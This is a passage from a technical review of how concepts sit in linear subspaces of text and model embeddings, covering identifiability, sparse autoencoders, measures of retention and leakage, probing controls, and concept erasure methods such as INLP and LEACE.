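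A sample can also contain too few of the concept's values. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity from recordings of 40 people, using vectors from the speech model HuBERT. On recordings of 40 different people, classifiers identified the speaker 49% of the time using only that subspace and 80% of the time using the full vectors. Estimating a subspace of the same size from 1,172 speakers raised accuracy within the subspace only to 61%. Concepts with an open-ended list of values, such as authors or products, would probably cause the same problem in text embeddings.

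### A subspace without fixed axes

With unlimited labelled data, the class means are unique, and so are the subspaces that depend only on them. Readouts may not be unique, because an embedding can hold the same information twice. Suppose we add a fourth coordinate equal to s to each toy embedding. The weights (1, −0.75, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) then both recover sentiment exactly, as does any average of the two. Naowarat and colleagues found evidence of such redundancy in the language model BERT's vectors for short biographies. After they removed the logistic-regression direction for gender, classifiers could still predict gender almost as accurately as before. The geometry of one good readout may therefore be a poor guide to the geometry of others.

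When a concept or family of concepts has several dimensions, data can determine the subspace but not the axes inside it. Tang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for several tasks that each assign a score w · x plus noise to a vector x, where the weight vectors w of all the tasks lie in one unknown subspace of dimension r. For each task, the average of the score multiplied by the centred vector is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Multiplying this by Σ⁻¹ gives w. If the tasks include r linearly independent weight vectors, these span the subspace. The proof assumes that the scores are linear in the vectors, that the noise is uncorrelated with them, and that Σ is known and invertible.

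In the toy example, let one task score texts by s + t and another by s − t. The method returns the weights (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −2, 0), which span the same plane as the readouts for sentiment and topic. But the plane doesn't show whether its natural axes are sentiment and topic or their sum and difference, because any rotation of the axes fits equally well if we adjust each task's coefficients to match.

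The tasks also have to stay separate. If half of them give high scores to praise and the other half give equally high scores to complaints, the pooled average is 0 and can't be used to find the direction, although any single task could.

Tang and colleagues applied a related method to hidden states of Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as country and capital. They kept the directions that covaried most with the labels and obtained subspaces of 68 to 73 dimensions. These directions generally differ from the main directions of a linear probe's weights, as in the toy example, although Tang and colleagues describe the two approaches as equivalent.

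### What variation across collections can identify

Rajendran and colleagues prove the stronger result that individual concepts can be recovered without a label for each text. They start from one base collection of texts and several filtered versions of it. In each filtered version, a text's chance of inclusion depends only on its values for certain concepts.

The case of a single concept shows why this works. Let u be the sentiment of a text, and suppose that a filter centred on b keeps the text with a probability proportional to e^(−(b − u)²/2σ²). Now compare two filters, centred on strong praise b₁ and mild praise b₂. The logarithm of the ratio between a text's probabilities in the two collections is

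(b₁ − b₂)u/σ² + constant,

because the terms in u² cancel. A model that estimates correctly which of the two collections a text came from must therefore calculate u, up to a shift and a change of scale. This holds however complicated the relation between u and the text's observable form may be.

For n concepts, the theorem typically needs the base collection and n + 1 filtered ones. Five concepts would take seven collections, even if the underlying representation had 1,000 dimensions. It also assumes that

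- a differentiable function turns each underlying vector into data and never gives two vectors the same result;
- the concepts correspond to linearly independent directions in the underlying space;
- the filters have normally distributed noise, as in the formula above;
- the filters vary enough in the concepts and values they select, and for any two concepts, at least one filter acts on the first but not the second.

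Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with up to four concepts and eight underlying dimensions. The recovered values explained at least 94% of the variance in the true ones.

The hardest assumption to meet with real texts is that each filter acts only on the intended concepts. For example, if star ratings are used to filter reviews by sentiment, but customers also give one star for late delivery, the collections will differ in how often they mention delivery, and a model that tells them apart will learn a mixture of sentiment and delivery. The theorem also guarantees only that some representation with linear concepts can be recovered from the data, not that an existing embedding model has learned it.

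### Why unlabelled texts are not enough

Without labels or filtered collections, the data generally fit more than one set of concepts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proved in 2018 that, for independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many other sets of factors, each a mixture of the true ones, produce exactly the same distribution of data. A method given only the data therefore cannot identify the true set, however much data it has.

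When two independent, normally distributed values have equal variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud, and rotating the axes by any angle gives another pair of independent normal values. The original axes therefore can't be identified from the data alone. The toy example has a similar ambiguity. The value st, which is sentiment with the restaurant labels swapped, is as evenly distributed as s and just as unrelated to topic, so the four unlabelled points are not enough to tell whether "sentiment" means s or st.

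Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. If we require concepts to be linear in the embedding, st drops out. Whitening turns the four toy points into the corners of a square, and its sides give the two remaining concepts, though not which is sentiment and which is topic. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses a related idea for CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. It proves that Varimax, a standard method for rotating principal components, finds the correct axes up to their order if the data meet certain statistical conditions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the impossibility theorem ignores structure that real data may have. It is hard to check that text embeddings have the required structure without already knowing the concepts.

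The most common extra assumption is sparsity: only a few of many possible concepts are present in any one text. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives conditions under which this is enough to recover the value of every concept. Suppose each column of a matrix A is the vector for one concept, and at most k concepts are active at once. If every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, two different combinations of active concepts can't produce the same vector. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a nonzero combination of at most 2k columns that equals zero, which contradicts their independence.

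This condition can hold even when there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, three vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel, meet it if only one concept is active at a time, but not if two can be active at once. Here A is assumed to be known, but a researcher who starts from unlabelled embeddings has to learn A as well.

### Sparse dictionaries for text embeddings

A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn those concept vectors from unlabelled data. It uses a long list of directions, called a dictionary, in which each entry is a feature. It multiplies an embedding by a matrix to get one activation for each feature, sets all but the largest few activations to 0, multiplies each remaining direction by its activation, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrix and the directions to minimise the squared distance between this sum and the original embedding. *Disentangling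 Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and Ye, 2024) was among the first papers to apply the method to text embeddings, using more than 420,000 abstracts from computer science and astronomy.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained dictionaries on embeddings that SimLM, a search model, produced for about 8.8 million passages and half a million search queries. Each dictionary had 32 times as many features as the embedding has coordinates. They ran searches with the reconstructed embeddings. The search score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results. For the last column, a language model saw nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

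| Features active per text | Variance lost | Search score | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | – | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

More active features preserve more of the embedding but are harder to interpret. Even with 128 active features, a tenth of the search score is lost. When Park and colleagues gave people short descriptions of a passage's active features, participants picked the right passage from ten candidates 94.3% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection. The dictionaries in *Latent Terms* avoid this problem but describe the hidden states of individual tokens, before the model combines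 them into a text embedding.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, learned dictionaries of features from E5-large embeddings of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. Each embedding has 1,024 coordinates. A dictionary of 12,288 features, with 32 active for each sentence, explained 92.6% of the variance. A dictionary of 4,096 features explained 91.4%, so reconstruction quality gives little guidance about the number of concepts.

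Some of Shin and Kim's features look like concepts, such as critics' reception of music or severe storm damage. Others follow spelling. One is active for sentences about "Rosetta" and "Rosemont", and another for sentences about the football club, the warship and the Greek hero all named Ajax. Shin and Kim cite the features' low average cosine of 0.04 as evidence that they represent distinct concepts. But random directions in 1,024 dimensions would also have cosines near 0, so the low average is no evidence that the directions mean anything.

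### Features that change from run to run

If a dictionary recovered the true concept vectors, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features often differ between runs. When they trained a dictionary of about 131,000 features on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

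Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same hidden states from GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity with some feature from that run was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises large activations instead of fixing their number, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the hidden states less accurately.

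The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them does little harm to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that they arise when many true directions share a small subspace, so that different runs choose different axes within it. They tested this on artificial data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the directions lay in a single plane. Features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while features for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

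In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features in one run also described the unstable features in other runs well. However, this shared subspace covers about 60% of the ambient dimension, by a soft count of directions similar to the participation ratio, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The explanation is plausible, but the artificial data support it more clearly than the hidden states do.

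Features can have readable descriptions and still fail this test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Park and colleagues' tests on SimLM show that many features have a recognisable theme, but they don't show that another run would find the same features.

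Repeating the training many times takes a lot of compute for large models. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six simple statistics from a single run predict which features will reappear. The best single predictor is how many other features point in similar directions, and features with more such neighbors are more likely to be stable. This seems to conflict with the artificial example, in which the features packed into a plane were the unstable ones. Part of the effect could come from the matching rule, because a crowded region offers more candidates for a match. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing each feature only one partner hardly changed their matches.

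All of these stability measurements come from the internal activity of language models. Shin and Kim did not compare dictionaries trained from different starting weights, so we don't know how many of their 12,288 features would reappear in another run. The test should take little compute, since Clavié and colleagues trained each of their 32,768-feature dictionaries in under two hours on a single GPU.

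## Testing whether a subspace holds the whole concept

Researchers usually check an estimated subspace by training a probe inside it. High accuracy shows that the subspace contains information about the concept, but the rest of the space may contain the same information. Naowarat and colleagues found an extreme case in a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict people's professions from short biographies. A linear probe on the full vectors identified the profession 84.1% of the time. A probe limited to a random subspace of about 28 dimensions did equally well, and a probe on everything outside that subspace scored 84.2%. The same accuracy inside a carefully estimated subspace would therefore be no evidence that information about professions is specific to that subspace.

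### Four measures

Naowarat and colleagues propose four measures for a pair of concepts. They split every vector into a part inside the first concept's subspace and a part outside it, then train new linear classifiers for both concepts on each part. In the table, "guessing" means always choosing the most common value.

| Measure | Definition | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the first concept inside the subspace | Accuracy on full vectors | Accuracy of guessing |
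| Leakage | Accuracy for the first concept outside it | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy on full vectors |
| Purity | Error rate for the second concept inside it | Error rate of guessing | Error rate on full vectors |
| Interference | Error rate for the second concept outside it | Error rate on full vectors | Error rate of guessing |

A subspace contains a concept if retention is high and leakage is low. The whole space meets both conditions perfectly, so those two measures are not enough. Purity and interference are not enough by themselves either, because a zero-dimensional subspace gets the best possible score on both.

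In the toy example, with sentiment as the first concept and topic as the second, three of the earlier estimators give different results:

| Sentiment part | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout line, along (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Displacement line, along (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Part that LEACE removes | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
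| Best case | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Projecting out the readout line leaves values of 1.6 for film praise, 0.4 for film complaint, −0.4 for restaurant praise and −1.6 for restaurant complaint. A single cut-off on these values still classifies sentiment correctly for three of the four texts. Projecting out the displacement line leaves no sentiment information, but positions along that line partly reveal the topic. LEACE avoids both problems by combining the two directions.

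Leakage has to be measured with a classifier trained after the subspace is removed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the hidden states of four language models. The researchers gave the models the same maths problems in eleven languages, then removed a ten-dimensional language subspace from the hidden states. In three models, a probe trained on the original vectors then identified the language only 24–36% of the time, which looks like successful removal. But probes trained on the altered vectors were at least 99.7% accurate in all four models, even after the researchers removed 100 dimensions. The subspaces came from one set of problems and the probes from another, so differences between the sets may explain why so much information remained.

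### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied the four measures to biographies, each labelled with one of 2 genders and one of 28 professions. They represented each biography by BERT's hidden state at a marker that stands for the whole text. This vector serves as a text embedding, although BERT was not built to embed texts. They used separate biographies for estimation, training and scoring.

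Each cell below gives two percentages, first for the gender subspace and then for the profession subspace. Purity and interference are error rates in predicting the other concept, which for the gender subspace is profession.

| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 60.3 / 53.4 | 99.1 / 74.3 | 70.0 / 4.6 | 25.3 / 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 77.7 | 98.7 / 63.8 | 70.0 / 13.5 | 25.5 / 0.8 |
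| LDA | 99.3 / 76.0 | 99.0 / 63.0 | 70.0 / 26.6 | 25.3 / 0.8 |
| Label covariance | 99.1 / 72.0 | 58.6 / 30.0 | 70.0 / 0.8 | 26.5 / 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 76.0 | 58.6 / 30.0 | 70.0 / 26.6 | 26.5 / 15.1 |
| Best case | 99.1 / 74.7 | 53.5 / 30.0 | 70.0 / 46.5 | 25.3 / 0.9 |
| Worst case | 53.5 / 30.0 | 99.1 / 74.7 | 25.3 / 0.9 | 70.0 / 46.5 |

The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retain gender fully, but the first leaks much more. A new classifier still identifies gender 98.7% of the time from what lies outside the logistic-regression subspace, compared with 58.6% for LEACE's. More than one subspace can therefore retain gender fully. Some retention scores exceed the best case because classifiers with fewer inputs sometimes generalise better to new texts.

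The redundancy described earlier in BERT's vectors could exist even if gender shifts the vectors along a single line. For example, when s is duplicated in a fourth coordinate of the toy embeddings, changing the sentiment still moves every text along (1, 0, 0, 1), and removing that line removes both copies. In BERT, removing the single label-covariance direction has nearly the same effect.

LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity because it measures the concept with the same readouts, and a linear classifier can undo the step that places those measurements along the displacement directions. Its leakage and interference match those of label covariance to within 0.1 points because the vectors left after LEACE contain the same linear information as the original vectors after a perpendicular projection removes the label-covariance subspace.

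Purity and interference are uninformative for the gender subspaces, since even a random subspace gets the best possible scores. A subspace with so few dimensions is unlikely to separate 28 professions or to overlap much with the directions that do. The two measures are more informative for the profession subspaces. A classifier identifies gender 73.4% of the time inside LEACE's profession subspace, and removing that subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Removing the logistic regression subspace causes no such damage, but it also leaves most of the information about profession in place. Some overlap may be unavoidable if gender and profession are correlated in the biographies.

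LEACE guarantees zero linear leakage only on the data used to fit it. On new biographies, classifiers still predicted gender with accuracy about 5 points above guessing. For the version of BERT with extra training on professions, accuracy was 68.5%, or 15 points above guessing.

The measures also depend on how much information about the concept the full vectors contain. If a model barely represents a concept, leakage is low whichever subspace is tested. Naowarat and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores directly between models, or between concepts with different numbers of values.

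### Concepts with an open-ended set of values

Speaker identity in the speech model HuBERT was much harder to capture in a subspace. The 40-dimensional LEACE subspace described earlier had only 49% retention for new speakers and 54.4% leakage, so more information lay outside the subspace than inside it. Speech sounds, which come from a fixed list of 39, had 82.6% retention and 29.6% leakage.

Using 1,172 speakers and 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions brought speaker retention to 77.4% and leakage down to 6.9%, close to the best cases of 80.0% and 2.7%. But purity fell from 89.0% with 40 dimensions to 30.2%, so the larger subspace also contained most of the information about speech sounds. A subspace can always hold more of a concept if it has more dimensions, so any claim that a subspace contains a concept should include the number of dimensions.

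### Control tasks and rank-limited probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, even if the vectors don't represent the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

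A linear probe trained on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network's high accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the vectors represent parts of speech.

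*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which suggested low selectivity, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can also come from the vectors, because vectors that clearly identify each word make any fixed labelling of words easier to recover.

Control tasks need adapting for text embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes them simply as random labels for inputs. If every input is a different text, no probe can predict such labels for new texts, and selectivity is just accuracy above chance. The random labels have to be assigned by something that recurs across texts, such as the product in a set of customer reviews. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all hidden states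 at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label. Another of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether a probe has learned anything beyond position.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used control tasks to interpret the number of dimensions a probe needs. They trained a linear projection into d dimensions together with a probe on its output, and looked for the smallest d with accuracy within five percentage points of the best. The ranges below cover several layers of ELMo and BERT, including the models' initial word vectors.

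| Task | ELMo, real | ELMo, control | BERT, real | BERT, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 5–6 | 256 | 4–10 | 26–256 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words | 3–5 | 256–512 | 5–6 | 24–256 |
| Which words are linked | 11–21 | 13–23 | 13–20 | 7–12 |

For the first two tasks, the real labels need far fewer dimensions than the random ones, so the low counts don't arise simply because the vectors vary little in most directions. The third control task has only three possible rules for each word, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect it was too easy.

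The projection was linear, but the probe after it was a small neural network, which could in principle distinguish all 45 tags from one coordinate by dividing it into intervals. The counts therefore show that a subspace of that size holds the information, but not that a linear probe could extract it. This distinction mattered little for part of speech, where linear probes with the same number of dimensions came within about one point of the neural network's accuracy and within four points of linear probes on the full vectors. For finding which words are linked, the linear probes with reduced dimensions scored up to ten points lower than the neural network.

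Rank-limited probes measure only how much of a concept a subspace retains. Hernandez and Andreas found small subspaces from which a probe can recover part of speech, but they did not test whether another probe could recover it from the remaining dimensions. BERT's gender results show that a probe can sometimes recover a concept from the remaining dimensions even when a very small subspace retains it fully.

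### Measuring information without a probe

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* replaces the probe with the language model's own predictions. It measures mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For grammatical number, this is how much a hidden state reveals about whether the next verb will be singular or plural.

Correlations can make a correct subspace seem incomplete. Suppose a model uses only two verb forms, "walk", always plural, 30% of the time, and "goes", always singular, 70% of the time. One direction encodes number and another encodes the choice of verb. After the number direction is removed, the choice of verb still reveals the number, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain.

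The proposed solution is to combine the part of one hidden state that lies inside the subspace with the part of another that lies outside it, as if the two were independent. The outside part is tested by holding it fixed and averaging the model's predictions over many inside parts. If the predicted grammatical number still depends on the outside part, that part itself affects number. In the example with two verb forms, the prediction does not depend on the outside part.

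The paper defines four criteria on this basis, which roughly match the four measures above. Its "containment" is close to purity. The table gives results for LEACE subspaces in the final hidden states, as ratios where 1 is ideal. The average also includes French grammatical gender and opinions about four aspects of restaurants.

| Criterion | Closest measure | Number, GPT-2 | Number, Llama 2 | Average |
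|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | High retention | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Erasure | Low leakage | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Containment | High purity | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Stability | Low interference | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.83 |

By this test, a one-dimensional subspace captures only about half of the information about number. The figure may be low partly because the mixed hidden states differ from any the model normally produces. In GPT-2, the parts inside and outside the subspace together account for only 74% of the original information. The difference in distribution can also push a ratio above 1.

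Researchers using this approach do not have to choose a second concept, because containment and stability cover all the other information in the hidden state about the next word. But the approach requires a model that predicts words, so it does not apply directly to text-embedding models.

### Information that a model contains and information it uses

All of these probes test whether the model forms a representation, not whether it uses that representation. Hernandez and Andreas cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on tasks that did not require certain linguistic features and found that probes could still detect those features.

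Tang and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses the subspaces they had estimated for relations such as country and capital. They gave Llama-3-8B one prompt with consistent examples of a relation and another with corrupted examples. Copying only the part of the hidden state that lies in the relation's subspace (68 to 73 dimensions) from the first run into the second restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying the other 4,000 or so dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

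The other dimensions didn't restore accuracy, but a probe might still recover the relation from them, so this result doesn't rule out leakage. Tang and colleagues also cite evidence that copying a subspace can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

Hernandez and Andreas removed small subspaces from BERT's last layer and tested grammatical agreement in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Removing a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but hardly changed its choice of verb form. The probability it gave to nouns of any kind in the noun position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. BERT therefore uses this subspace for a specific distinction, at least in its final prediction step. The test used only three sets of 13 sentences, with four versions of each sentence.

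A subspace can also control behaviour without holding the whole concept. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, replacing the part of a hidden state inside the number subspace made GPT-2 and Llama 2 rank the chosen verb form higher nearly as reliably as they had originally ranked the correct one higher, but the subspace had an encapsulation of only about 0.5. Punglia and colleagues found a similar gap for language. In Qwen2.5-7B, one set of edits to a ten-dimensional language subspace reduced the share of answers in the requested language from 99.8% to 80.6%, but probes could still identify the language almost perfectly after such a subspace was completely removed from a single layer.

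### Tests on text-embedding models

No study appears to have reported all four measures for a current text-embedding model. Řeháček and colleagues came close to reporting two of them for their urgency scores for search queries. The scores' agreement with the oncologists' grades is a form of retention, and the share of the score that topic explains is related to purity. But the researchers did not test how well a classifier could predict urgency from the rest of the embedding.

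In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about documents' source or language from the embeddings of ten models. They evaluated the results on search and clustering. In their main experiments, they fitted LEACE to the same documents they altered, so zero linear leakage was guaranteed for those documents and isn't evidence about new ones.

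*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) comes closer to comparing what a concept's representation captures with what it leaves out. It uses a sparse autoencoder to identify language-related features in multilingual-e5-large embeddings. Keeping only those features produces clear clusters by language, and suppressing them makes the clusters overlap much more. These results resemble high retention and reduced leakage, but the evidence is two-dimensional plots rather than classifier scores. The selected features also need not form a flat subspace.

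In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) removed language subspaces of different sizes from language models used to produce text embeddings. They estimated the subspaces from 15 languages. Scores on an English benchmark peaked when they removed about 14 dimensions and declined gradually as they removed more. They suggest that larger subspaces include useful information about meaning, which would be a form of interference. A benchmark average can't show which information was lost or how much information about language remained.

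The missing test should be fairly easy to run. One of the collections that Fan and colleagues used has 3,211 documents, each labelled with one of three sources and one of 21 policy areas. Researchers could divide it into three parts and measure all four quantities for each model, although a larger collection would give more reliable estimates.

The test should also include a non-linear classifier. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that such classifiers can often still recover a concept after linear erasure. If the embeddings have length 1, the squared lengths of the removed and remaining parts add up to 1 after a perpendicular projection, so the length of the remaining part reveals the length of the removed part. If strongly worded reviews lie further along the sentiment line than neutral ones, a non-linear classifier could use the remaining length to tell them apart, even if no linear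 classifier could distinguish praise from complaint.

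## Removing a concept by projection, and what remains

If one subspace held everything that embeddings encode about a concept, projecting out that subspace would remove the concept completely. Leakage, one of the four measures, would then fall to chance. Researchers first tried this with gender in word vectors, and the failures of that attempt led to the methods now used on text embeddings.

### Taking gender out of word vectors

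In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on news text and scaled to length 1. These vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to what?" with "nurse". The researchers generated the 150 word pairs that best matched the offset between "she" and "he". Crowd workers rated each pair, and most raters judged the pair stereotyped in 19% of cases.

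Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" and subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its words, which keeps the difference that the pairs share. They then applied PCA. One component explained most of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction. They subtracted the projection onto this direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

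After the projection, the workers judged only 6% of the top pairs to be stereotyped, and the doctor analogy returned "physician". The vectors scored 57.0 on a standard analogy test both before and after.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained. They chose the 500 words with the strongest male association in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female association, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, which groups vectors around centres without using labels, to split the altered vectors into two groups. These groups matched the original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. In another test, a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. They got similar results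 for a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in its last coordinate, which users can then drop. The classifier's accuracy on that version was 96.5%.

After the gender direction was removed, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". This is because removing a direction changes the dot product of two words only by the product of their components along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average component of 0.08 for 327 occupations, so the dot product of two typical occupations changes by only about 0.006 before rescaling, which hardly affects which words are neighbours. They had noticed such indirect associations and reported that "receptionist" became less strongly associated with "softball" relative to "football", but they found the overall effect hard to quantify.

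Linear structure can explain these results without a curved encoding of gender. With two groups, k-means divides the space by a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could also have recovered the associations. Male-associated and female-associated words also differ on average along directions other than the one estimated from ten pairs.

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested whether gender bias lies on a curved surface. They replaced PCA in the original method with kernel PCA, which finds directions among a large set of non-linear functions of the coordinates. If the surface were curved, this version should have removed more of the bias. They concluded that a linear subspace does capture gender bias well, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that the kernel version did not improve on the linear one. However,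 these are two versions of one method, and both may miss the same information. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* cites Gonen and Goldberg's doubts as a reason for taking a different approach.

### Removing whatever a classifier can find

Later methods use labeled examples instead of a few word pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the direction of its weights, and repeats both steps until a new classifier fails to predict the concept (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*).

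In the toy example, logistic regression with almost no regularisation gives weights along (0.8, −0.6, 0). Projecting out that line leaves each text with the single value 0.6s + t, where s is sentiment and t is topic. A new logistic regression on these values puts its cut-off at 0, by symmetry, and gets only half of the texts right. A researcher who relied on accuracy would stop there, even though a cut-off at 1 gets sentiment right 75% of the time. The loss is 0.55, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so a researcher who used it instead would run another round, which would remove the only line left and all information about topic.

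Gender remained 98.7% readable in BERT after one such direction was removed, so INLP would need many rounds, and each round can also remove other information.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the projection itself. They start from the hypothesis that some subspace fully contains the information about gender. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) presents this method, R-LACE, as a game in which one player adjusts a linear predictor to recover the concept and the other adjusts a projection of limited rank to make the predictor fail. If the projection may remove only one line from the plane of the toy embeddings, the best choice is (1, 0, 0), the difference between the mean embeddings for praise and complaint. Removing any other line leaves values that still correlate with sentiment.

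### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a formula. The formula is based on the fact that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the embeddings have zero covariance with the concept's labels.

Each label's covariance with the embedding is a multiple of the difference between that label's mean embedding and the overall mean, so the covariances are all 0 exactly when every label has the same mean embedding.

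If the classes have the same mean embedding, then for any linear predictor and any convex loss, some constant guess does at least as well as the predictor. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Replacing the predictions within each class by their average therefore doesn't raise the loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its prediction at the class mean. Since the classes share one mean, the replacement is the same constant for every text.

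If the covariance is not 0, some linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. The constant guess gives every coordinate of the embedding a weight of 0. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a negative multiple of the covariance, both for squared error and for the loss used in logistic regression. Moving the weights a small step in the direction of the covariance therefore lowers the loss.

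The guarantee covers convex losses, which include these two. Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a linear cut-off can sometimes beat guessing on accuracy even when the means are equal.

### The smallest change that erases a concept

Many linear maps make the class means equal, including one that sets every embedding to 0. LEACE is the one that moves the embeddings least, by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, let x be a centred embedding, Σ the covariance matrix and c the covariance with the label. We subtract some linear function Qx from x, and the covariance becomes c − Qc, so erasure requires Qc = c. Each row q of Q gives the change in one coordinate, and its dot product with c must equal that coordinate of c. The average squared change in the coordinate is qᵀΣq, which under this condition is smallest when q is a multiple of Σ⁻¹c. All rows are therefore multiples of one vector,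 and the result is

x − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The vector Σ⁻¹c is the readout from linear regression, so this is the general form of the edit described earlier for the toy embeddings.

| Treatment of the toy embeddings | What remains | Best linear cut-off for sentiment | Length of topic vector | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe direction | 0.6s + t | 75% | 1 | 0.64 |
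| Project out the mean difference | 0.8t | 50% | 0.8 | 1.36 |
| LEACE | t | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Projecting out the probe direction changes the embeddings less than LEACE does, which is possible only because it doesn't fully erase sentiment.

Holstege and colleagues prove that LEACE's advantage over projecting out the mean difference can disappear. If two projections delete the same directions, an invertible linear map connects their results, so a linear classifier trained afterwards without regularisation makes the same predictions on both. In the toy example, the new classifier would use larger weights on 0.8t. But a search system compares embeddings by cosine and has no weights to refit. If the embeddings also contained other concepts, shortening the topic vector would reduce the topic's influence on the ranking.

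### When the concept is correlated with something useful

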